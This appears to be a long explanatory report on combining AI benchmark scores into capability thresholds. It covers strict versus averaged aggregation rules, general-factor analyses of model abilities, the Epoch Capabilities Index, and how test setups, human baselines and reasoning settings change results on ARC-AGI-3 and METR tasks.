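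Fourati reports a score of 24%, down from an arithmetic mean of 58%. The extra point in that mean matches a working memory score of 5 out of 10, where the published table has 4. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7% by the same method.

The middle column shows a weakness in the method. Raising memory from 0% to 1% adds a tenth of a point to the ordinary average and 13 points to the coherence score. Setting the floor at 0.01 would raise the coherence score by the same amount with no change in the system. Fourati chose a floor too small to affect real scores, and it doesn't change the nine nonzero ones, but it largely determines the size of the penalty for a zero. A human grader would struggle to distinguish a memory score of 0% from one of 1%, so the measure is most sensitive where the tests are probably least precise.

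The range of p is also a choice. Averaging from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45%.

The right-hand column shows Fourati's own thought experiment, in which GPT-5's memory score rises to 30% and nothing else changes. The coherence score more than doubles, while the arithmetic mean rises by three points. Fourati takes this as a sign that closing one critical gap can greatly strengthen a whole system. That may be true, but the calculation can't demonstrate it, because that assumption is built into the formula.

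Fourati offers some outside evidence for the measure. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored roughly 6% on another hard reasoning test, close to its 7% on the measure. This is weak evidence for preferring the measure, because the percentages are on unrelated scales, the comparison covers only two models, and a model could get much better at puzzles without any gain in memory.

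### Real models change places

Fourati also applied the method to 17 benchmarks on which Google had published results for four models released in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro came first with a coherence score of 67%, compared with an ordinary average of 72%.

The rule matters more for the models ranked below the top one. GPT-5.1 averages 58% on the 17 benchmarks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 57%. At p = −1, their order reverses, with GPT-5.1 at 11% and Claude at 17%. Two benchmarks account for most of the reversal. On finding items on a computer screen, GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude scored 36.2%. On a very hard mathematics contest, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude scored 1.6%. This 0.6-point difference affected the result more than the 33-point difference on the screen benchmark.

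A weakness at using screens could well limit what an agent can do, but failing a contest that nearly everybody fails does not make a system less general than people. A strict rule should therefore measure each domain against a human standard rather than by raw benchmark percentages, which depend on how hard the questions are.

### When points are not comparable

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates two questions that averaging conflates. One is whether the scores share a scale, so that a gain of 0.05 in law means as much as a gain of 0.05 in mathematics. The other is whether a gain in mathematics should offset a failure in law at all. Putting both scores between 0 and 1 does not answer either question.

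Giving each domain equal weight does not guarantee that each has equal influence on the ranking. If every model scores between 95% and 97% in reading and between 10% and 90% in planning, the planning scores will determine almost the whole ranking.

Reynolds accepts a weighted sum for describing a system, but not when the intended use has a bottleneck or a red line. Reynolds's example is legal research, where skill with numbers does not make up for citing a case that cannot be found. A danger threshold has the reverse problem, because weakness in one area can offset a dangerous ability in another. A system that can already break into a bank should not score as safe because it has poor musical judgment.

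Counting the domains in which a system reaches human level avoids the need for a common scale, because each score is compared only with the human standard in its own domain. But it loses information, since a near miss and a complete failure are counted the same way.

### The rules agree at 100%

Fourati's objection applies more to partial scores than to the definition of AGI they come from. In *A Definition of AGI*, each domain earns at most ten points and a system needs all 100, so superhuman mathematics can't make up for missing memory. With the threshold at 100, the mean, the geometric mean, the minimum and a count of perfect domains all give the same result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore reads the definition as requiring parity in every domain.

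The rules diverge as soon as the threshold drops below 100%. If the mean of n capped scores must reach T, the lowest score can be as low as

1 − n(1 − T)

or zero if that is negative. With ten domains, a threshold of 95% allows one domain to be as low as 50%, and a threshold of 90% allows one to be zero. This affects how to read the forecast by Khoja and Hiscott, which is for a score of at least 95%. A system could fulfil it with half marks for memory.

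Khoja and Hiscott's essay also describes AI as already halfway to AGI, which is true of GPT-5's mean score. GPT-5's lowest domain score was zero, and five of its ten domain scores were above 50%. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system could total 90% despite scoring zero for memory storage, and recommends publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

Averages within a domain can also hide gaps. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning despite getting zero for adaptation, one of the domain's five abilities. Fourati recalculated the domain score with a geometric mean and got 19% with the published weights or 5% with equal weights. The hearing score fell from about 60% to almost zero because GPT-5 got zero for rhythm, musical judgment and telling speech sounds apart. Anyone who chooses a strict rule has to specify the level at which it applies. A rule applied to every narrow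 ability would exempt a system that could do everything except tell which of two notes is higher.

### Gaps that someone else can fill

A threshold on the minimum score can classify a system as safe because of a gap that hardly limits it. GPT-5 scores zero for memory and would fall below any such threshold, but an agent that keeps searchable notes can recall much of what it needs. *A Definition of AGI* discounts such workarounds as brittle. *a bad definition of agi*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that written step-by-step reasoning should then count as a workaround too, since it uses strength in writing to cover weakness in logic. If evaluators discount every workaround, the reply argues, people could live for a century alongside obviously general systems that never meet the definition. The objection is persuasive for a safety threshold, which should give credit for notes that work.

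A developer could exploit the rule by leaving one unimportant ability untrained. A system that couldn't hear would stay indefinitely below a threshold that required a minimum score in each of ten domains, even though adding a speech recognition program would give it most of what it lacked.

One remedy is to replace each score with the higher of the system's own score and the score it could reach with easily available help. The minimum then applies to the adjusted scores. Speech recognition is easy to get, so a zero for hearing would hardly count. Help with planning is harder to get, because the system would have to recognize a bad plan, so a low planning score would stay low. Evaluators would have to estimate what help is available and revise their estimates as tools improve.

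Measurement error also makes a strict rule too reassuring, because the rule can miss systems that are above the bar. Burnell and colleagues, whose profiles use this kind of rule, want evaluators to state the uncertainty in every score, partly because a model can give very different answers when it repeats a task. Suppose a system is above the bar in all ten domains and has a 95% chance of passing each test. If the errors are independent, it will pass all ten only about 60% of the time. For a safety decision, evaluators could treat a system as above the bar in a domain unless the evidence clearly shows that it is below.

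### Averages that hide an unfinished project

A lenient rule has the opposite problem. System B would cross a threshold set at a mean of 0.5, although it could not finish any project that needed one of its four missing abilities. A regulator using that threshold would require safeguards designed for autonomous systems even though B could not yet act as one. B might still need safeguards because of its six strengths, but testing those strengths would show that more directly.

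A strict rule for combining scores also does not guarantee that a system can finish a project if the required score is too low. System A comfortably exceeds a minimum of 0.5 but would complete the ten-ability project only 0.6% of the time. A system with equal scores would need 0.93 in every domain to complete it half the time.

How far one ability can make up for another in real work is an empirical question, and the answer affects what tests can reveal. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a simulation with a setting that ranges from averaging a task's demands to nearly a weakest-link rule, in which the hardest demand drives performance. The researchers kept average accuracy at 60% and checked how well they could recover the simulated systems' abilities from the systems' results.

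Every task required the ability to integrate and control information. The correlation between this ability's true and recovered levels was 0.61 under averaging and 0.90 near the weakest-link end. For semantic memory, or knowledge of facts and meanings, the correlation rose from 0.73 to 0.91, though for one ability that 92% of tasks required, it fell from 0.89 to 0.72. Still, if strengths can cover for weaknesses in a task, success at the task often won't show which abilities a system has. Evaluators who expect a lot of this substitution therefore have more reason to test domains separately as well as testing whole projects.

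### Sudden crossing through the weakest domain

Under a strict rule, a system can stay below the threshold for years and then cross it with one small improvement. Suppose the rule requires at least 0.5 in all ten domains. A system passed that bar in nine domains long ago and now scores 0.9 in each of them, but it scores only 0.45 in memory. When its memory score reaches 0.5, its mean score rises only from 0.855 to 0.86, but its classification changes from safe to dangerous.

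In this case the verdict changes suddenly, but the system's abilities barely change. If the scores are chances of success, its chance of completing a project that needs all ten abilities rises from 17% to 19%. But a new method could improve memory much more at once. A jump in the memory score from 0.05 to 0.9 would raise the chance of completing the project from 2% to 35%, while the mean score would rise from 0.815 to 0.9. Somebody watching the mean would see only moderate progress when the system had become able to do a new kind of work.

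GPT-5 was more than one step from the threshold. Fixing its memory would have raised its lowest score only to 0.3, its score for speed, and three other domains were at 0.4. A sudden crossing becomes likely once developers have closed all the gaps but one.

The last gap may also be the hardest to forecast. *Continual Learning*, a blog post on the ability to keep learning from experience, points out that researchers can extrapolate from a rising curve but not from a score that has stayed at zero. Khoja and Hiscott nevertheless put dates on their forecast and expect most of the remaining work to be ordinary research and engineering. The disagreement is partly about whether a score of zero means no progress. A test that gave credit for remembering something for an hour, then a day, then a week might show a trend that a pass-or-fail test misses.

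If reaching the threshold triggers safeguards, a developer that waits for a system to pass in the tenth domain has no time to prepare them. The developer could start preparing when the system passes in eight domains, and test it with the best available substitute for each missing ability, such as notes or a hired specialist. If a substitute lets the system finish projects that it could not finish alone, the safeguards should start then, even though the system's own score in the missing domain has not improved.

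## Checking whether one number describes general ability

If a model's scores in different domains always rose and fell together, the rule for combining them would matter little. A good result in mathematics would imply good results in planning, memory and persuasion, and an evaluator could replace the list of domains with one number. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether one number can describe a person's abilities, and since 2023 researchers have applied psychologists' methods to AI models.

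### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on the others. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such tendency. Spearman found positive correlations between tests that seemed to have little in common, and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explained them.

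*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews more than a century of research and reports that one factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's test scores. When researchers build sets of tests independently, the values of *g* they obtain correlate above 0.95. The factor also predicts how far people go in education and how well they do at work.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the general factor, *g*. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and others have linked it to the speed at which the brain processes information. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that every test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap. A later theory holds that as a child develops, growth in one ability promotes growth in others. All these explanations predict positive correlations between tests,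 so the correlations alone can't show which is right. AI researchers have the same difficulty, because a general factor in models could come from a shared mechanism, shared training data, or newer models being better at everything.

### Working out a general factor by hand

Suppose four models take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
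| W | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| X | 40 | 60 | 20 | 120 |
| Y | 60 | 40 | 60 | 160 |
| Z | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |

The average on every test is 50. In mathematics the models are −30, −10, 10 and 30 points from the average, and in coding they are −30, 10, −10 and 30. To find the correlation, we multiply each model's two numbers and add the results, which gives 900 − 100 − 100 + 900 = 1,600. We then divide by 2,000, the sum of the squared distances on either test, and get 0.8. The same steps give 0.8 for mathematics and reading, and 0.4 for coding and reading. All three correlations are positive, as Spearman's were.

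Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation. Equal weights of 1/√3 are close to the best choice here. The models' total scores are −70, −30, 10 and 90 points from their average, and the squares of these distances add up to 14,000. Weighting each test by 1/√3 divides this sum by 3, which gives 4,667. The corresponding sums for the three separate tests add up to 3 × 2,000 = 6,000, so this one number accounts for 77.8% of the variation. The best possible weights, 0.64 for mathematics and 0.54 for each of the others, raise the share only to 78.3%.

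The difference between coding and reading accounts for another 20%, which is most of what remains. It matters most for model X, which scores 60 in coding and 20 in reading. Someone who knew only X's total would expect the two scores to be similar.

Factor analysis has a similar purpose but first sets aside any variation that belongs to a single test, including measurement error. It then analyzes only the variation that tests share, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable. The number of tests matters too. If every pair of n tests has correlation r, the largest principal component accounts for

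(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

of the variation. When r is 0.5, that is 67% for three tests but 54% for twelve. A high percentage from a short list of tests is therefore weaker evidence than the same percentage from a long one.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Developers rarely run old models on new tests, or new models on old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has to compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

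score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

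A model tested on two benchmarks makes it possible to compare models tested on only one of them. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark with difficulty 0, so its capability is 0. A middle model scores 88% on that benchmark, so its capability is 2. It also scores 50% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. A new model that scores 73% on the hard benchmark has a capability of 3, which is three units above the old model, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

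Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and different units.

A single number predicted scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also predicted METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, better than a leading test of graduate-level science did.

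Ho and colleagues nevertheless say that one number "of course" cannot cleanly capture a model's abilities, and that they chose it for simplicity. Some of their prediction errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image benchmark. The benchmarks also lean toward mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence on the result without adding any new questions.

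The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also objects that the size of an ECI unit depends on the S-shaped curve used to fit the scores. Another curve might fit equally well and give different gaps between models. The order of the models would probably change little, so the objection is less serious for a threshold, which only has to separate systems above a line from those below it. It is more serious for forecasting when a system will reach the line, which requires knowing how far away the line is.

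### Studies that find one dominant factor

The largest early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), analyzed 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. According to Krakauer, the general factor explained about 66% of the variation, somewhat more than in people. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor "achievement" because it resembled accumulated knowledge, and they found little evidence of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If they are right, a model could have a high general score and still do badly in new situations, where a system acting alone would most need to do well.

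Haznitrama and colleagues ran a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark was strongly related to it. They took this as a sign that the benchmarks are largely redundant.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard on which one operator tests every model the same way, removing differences between testers. The analysis covered 96 configurations that had taken all 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one effort setting, so some models appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, and Zhu wanted to know whether they measure something that academic tests miss. The largest component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. If every pair of benchmarks had correlated at that level, the largest component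 would have accounted for 81%.

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If each subject needed a separate ability, the gap between the two should be much larger.

### Studies that find several

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variation), text prediction (31%) and reasoning (17%). Comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51, but the correlation between reasoning and text prediction was only 0.22 and not clearly different from zero. Perplexity, which measures text prediction, may therefore be a poor single measure of general ability.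 Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so the same change might improve one ability and harm another.

This evidence is limited because the newest of the 29 models dates from early 2023, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistical model fitted the data poorly. A second method, which works better with small samples, produced a similar grouping of tasks.

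The number of factors also depends on the rule researchers use to decide how many to keep. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is larger than the equivalent factor in random data. Kaiser's rule keeps any factor that accounts for more variation than one average test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) combined Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variation, and found eight factors, including understanding long documents, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) kept five factors from 19 reasoning tasks, all from one benchmark.

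| Study | Tests | Rule for counting factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variation | 8 |

The studies that used more tests found more factors, which makes sense because an ability can't form its own factor unless several tests measure it. Requiring the factors to account for 85% of the variance would also have kept at least two factors in Zhu's data, where the largest accounts for 79.4%.

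Another test is whether extra factors improve predictions. Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the rest. For the four work benchmarks, a plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement was too large to be chance with the methods that predicted best, but with another family of methods, three factors did worse than the average. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted unseen answers best. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, this structure gave the correct one a higher predicted chance of being correct 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone.

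One number therefore accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores, but a small, real part is left over. That part may be what matters for a threshold, because it could include a gap in planning ability.

### The pattern called "Claudiness"

The variation that a single number misses can reflect differences between developers. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its weights were all positive and similar in size. The second was only slightly larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at using computers and carrying out office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from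 OpenAI.

The analysis dates from late 2025. A year later, Alpöge and Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, so Anthropic's models were not permanently weak in mathematics. Developers seem able to change a model's profile within a year, so an evaluator can't assume that a new model has the same gaps as the last one.

Krakauer looked for changes over time across the industry, using 39 models and 14 benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 64% among models released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer interprets this as growing specialization.

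The data do not fully support that conclusion. Krakauer concedes that the earlier group has only eight models and the later one only four. Some of the benchmarks had also become too easy for the best models by then. When every model scores near 100%, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers correlations. When Krakauer instead added models one by one to a single pool, the largest component stayed above 90%.

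### Pooling models released years apart

That growing pool has a different weakness. It mixes old models with new ones, so unrelated abilities will look related if both improve over time. Suppose four models from 2023 and four from 2026 take two tests.

| Year | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | 20 |
| 2023 | 20 | 40 |
| 2023 | 40 | 20 |
| 2023 | 40 | 40 |
| 2026 | 60 | 60 |
| 2026 | 60 | 80 |
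| 2026 | 80 | 60 |
| 2026 | 80 | 80 |

Within each year, the correlation between planning and persuasion scores is zero. A 2026 model that scores 80 in planning is as likely to score 60 in persuasion as 80. But across all eight models the correlation is 0.8, and the largest principal component accounts for 90% of the variation. An analyst who ignored the dates would conclude that the two abilities were almost the same.

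Real benchmarks are less extreme. Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, and the largest component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the main factor's share of the variation the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu's sample was small, so the true fall could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points. Both estimates still show a strong general factor among models of the same age.

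Adjusting for the date may also remove too much. Newer models are more capable, and if a single underlying ability were improving every year, subtracting the trend would remove some of its effect along with the coincidental correlation. The adjusted figure is better for comparing two models released in the same month, while the unadjusted one is better for predicting whether next year's models will be stronger in most tested domains.

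Model size has a similar effect to release date. Kearns found that one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation on the 19 reasoning tasks, and that larger models scored higher on it. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. When Kearns built a statistical model that included size and used an S-shaped curve like the ECI's, the dominant factor split into two, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. The split was almost the same with the curve but without size, so much of the apparent dominance may have come from fitting straight lines to scores that level off near 0 and 100%.

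Leaderboards also contain many modified copies of a few base models, as Hardy and colleagues point out. If one base model happens to be good at both law and chemistry, a hundred copies of it will make the two subjects look connected. A study of 4,000 entries can therefore contain far less independent evidence than its size suggests.

### What developers choose to train

Even among models of the same age, a general factor might result from market incentives. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but customers want models that can do everything and the leading developers can afford to supply them.

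Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic focused on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers also spend heavily on specialized training data for particular industries, which would make less sense if skills spread freely between subjects. Neither point is strong, since specialized training in one field might also improve others.

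The choice of benchmarks can also create a general factor. Researchers write tests that distinguish between current models, and developers then train their models to do well on them. Abilities that nobody tests don't affect the factor, and neither do abilities that every model lacks, such as loading a washing machine in the humanoid robot test.

One way to distinguish the two possibilities is to invent a test unlike anything in the training data and see whether general ability predicts the results. Epoch AI suggests this but notes that outsiders do not know what the training data contain. In a small example from Haznitrama and colleagues, their picture version of Raven's pattern test had a correlation of only 0.09 with models' average scores on standard benchmarks, which suggests a separate ability. But when they combined it with their memory and card-sorting tests, the combined score had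 a correlation of 0.86. Both figures are very uncertain because they come from only ten models.

The difference between the worlds matters for safety because a developer in the contingent world could leave a dangerous ability untrained and still sell a useful product. In the deep world, making a model better at mathematics will also make it better at persuasion and hacking, whether the developer wants this or not.

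### Where people fit on the scale

A general factor ranks models against each other, so it doesn't show whether they meet a breadth threshold, which compares them with people. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 in long-term memory. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and one component accounts for all the variation. But if the human standard is 50 in each domain, every model passes in mathematics and fails in memory.

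A single scale could still serve as a breadth threshold if evaluators tested people too. Let H_b be the score that the chosen people get on benchmark b. The ECI formula can be rearranged to give the capability a model needs to match them:

C ≥ D_b + (1 ÷ α_b) × ln(H_b ÷ (1 − H_b))

The table applies this to three invented benchmarks, with α_b = 1 for each.

| Benchmark | Difficulty for models | Human score | Capability needed |
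|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 3.0 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Reading | 0.0 | 90% | 2.2 |
| Visual puzzles | 2.5 | 95% | 5.4 |

A rule that requires any two of the three domains (k = 2) becomes a threshold at 2.2 on the scale, and a rule that requires all three becomes a threshold at 5.4. A model at 3.0 would pass the first threshold but fall far short of the second. The position of the threshold therefore still depends on the four choices from the first section: the human standard, k, n and the list of domains.

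The strict line also depends on the benchmark where people are furthest ahead, which is often one where models have done badly. Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them. An evaluator who used such an estimate would set the line too high, and a system could match people in every domain before its overall number reached the line.

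People do not fit on the scale as neatly as models do. Most adults solve almost all abstract visual puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, and a single position on the scale cannot describe both. A 2026 extension of the ECI gave each test-taker four separate abilities and included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. It predicted unseen scores much better than the one-ability version.

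By late August 2026, the extension put the best models above every human group in scientific knowledge. They were reaching the level of a skilled generalist in agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model does by itself. They had probably passed the average adult at solving unfamiliar puzzles but were still behind experts. The fourth ability was based on old question-and-answer tests that nobody had run on recent models. One overall number would have hidden these differences, which decide whether a system passes a strict threshold.

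These results are less certain than they look. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis gave conflicting results about the abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, only six of ten runs gave the result above. In the other four, the best models were still below the average adult on unfamiliar puzzles but close to surpassing every human group in agentic work. The science result also overstates what models can do in a laboratory, because wide recall raises scores on the tests. On one of them, chemistry experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

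The tasks that are hard for models also often differ from those that are hard for people. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of their tests were hardest for people and for ten models. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had patterns of difficulty that matched people's about as well as people's matched each other's. The other eight models' patterns either didn't match people's at all or tended toward the reverse, with the models doing relatively well where people did badly. A person who passes a hard test can usually pass an easier one in the same subject, but an evaluator can't safely assume this of most of these models.

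### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

The dispute over general intelligence became a public argument in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast. According to The Decoder, he argued that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized. He said people think of themselves as general because they can't see what they are unable to do. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

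Hassabis argued that people evolved to hunt and gather but went on to invent chess, science and modern engineering. According to Webull, LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words. He accepted that a brain could in theory carry out any computation, but said that it would be hopelessly inefficient at most of them and could represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. He later wrote a paper with researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere proposing to replace AGI as a goal, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*.

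LeCun and Hassabis can both be right, because LeCun judges human ability against every problem that could exist and Hassabis judges it against the problems our ancestors faced. Factor analysis doesn't settle the matter, because a general factor shows only that scores rise together on the tests someone chose. LeCun could accept that without agreeing that the underlying ability is general.

Developers also disagree about how far present methods will go. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted AI would reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade and thought it would need models that differ from today's. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini program, took a position between them. In The Decoder, he said in effect that reasoning keeps becoming more general but that models could not yet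 learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The Riemann proof has since been a breakthrough in mathematics. Learning from experience is closer to long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

If a single ability lies behind most skills and keeps improving, evaluators could track one number and test the full list of domains only as that number approached the breadth threshold. Models would still reach the human standard in some domains before others, because it is harder to reach in some, but the order would be fairly predictable. A developer would find it hard to keep a model just below the threshold by leaving out one ability, since progress elsewhere would tend to improve that ability too.

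If abilities depend on separate training, the single number is much less useful as a warning. A company could train a model in computer security and persuasion, and the model might become dangerous while its average barely changed. Evaluators would have to test every important model in every domain on the list. They would also need to know what the developer had trained for, because past correlations would hold only as long as developers kept the same priorities.

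LeCun's view is a stronger objection to the term AGI than to a breadth threshold. A threshold can specify domains and a human standard whether or not those domains add up to general intelligence. Karnofsky's argument about a population of AI workers also depends only on the jobs people do, even if those jobs are a small fraction of all possible tasks. But if human intelligence is as specialized as LeCun says, a list based on human abilities will omit useful things that machines can do and people can't. A system might use one of those abilities to get around a weakness in a listed domain, and evaluators who tested only human skills would not anticipate it.

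## Testing a system and reading the results

Once evaluators have chosen the domains, the human standard and the combining rule, they still have to produce the scores. For a broad set of tests, the work has five stages:

1. Fix the exact version of the model, its tools and its limits on time and computing.
2. Test people on the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. Look for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation.
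4. Run every task several times.
5. Report a range for each domain instead of a single score.

### Fixing the version and the tools

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that asks a model to fix 500 real bugs in published software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the prompt, the tools, the token limits, and the 16 problems that Epoch leaves out because they do not run reliably on its computers. The model has no network access, and Epoch deletes the later history of each program so that the model cannot look up the fix. Epoch gives every change to the setup a new version number. In February 2026 it upgraded the tools and limits, and scores rose significantly. Without the version number, readers could have mistaken the gain for progress in the models.

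*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) had much less control. It tested the models through another company's website, which hid the exact versions and settings and could change them without notice. It also left web search on, although the exams and answer keys were public. The paper acknowledges that nobody can repeat the study exactly, and that the scores are an upper limit on what the models could do without looking anything up.

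Tools made an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs it, uses two setups. In the standard setup, every model gets the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup lets a model use its developer's features for preserving its reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations.

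ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's best scores as 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. Forlini's report at launch gave 66% for the standard setup. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Switching to the adapted setup added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, while switching to GPT-6.2 Astra added fewer than eight points on the standard setup.

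OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about the test setup in August. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI replied that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software as well as the model. ARC Prize defended a common setup as the only fair way to compare developers. That is a good reason to use the standard score in a ranking, but a danger threshold concerns the whole system, so it should be based on the score from a setup adapted to the model.

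### Testing people under the same conditions

ARC Prize set a human standard for ARC-AGI-3 by having about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, play the games. The standard for each level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than this standard.

Leaving out the people who failed makes this standard stricter than it sounds. If 100 people try a level and 60 finish it, the median finisher ranks about 30th, while the median player ranks about 50th and might need twice as many moves. A model whose result falls between the two would do worse than the median finisher but better than the median player.

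Tools can also make the comparison unfair. In a third setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers, planners and small libraries for particular games. The human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the model's score in this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

METR usually gives people and models the same instructions and tools. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human testers are professionals in software, machine learning or computer security, with about five years' experience on average. METR also uses only successful attempts when it calculates how long a task takes people. Its results therefore compare a model with a skilled person who can do the task. This comparison suits a standard based on professionals but not one based on the median adult.

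### Getting the best performance

Most leading models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An evaluator who tested only at low reasoning effort with the standard setup would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 99.9%. Evaluators have to try several settings, because more reasoning does not always help. With the same setup, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

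METR uses a small practice set of tasks to choose the tools and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then measures the model on a separate, larger set. If evaluators tuned the tools on the tasks used for the final score, the result would partly reflect their knowledge of those tasks. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

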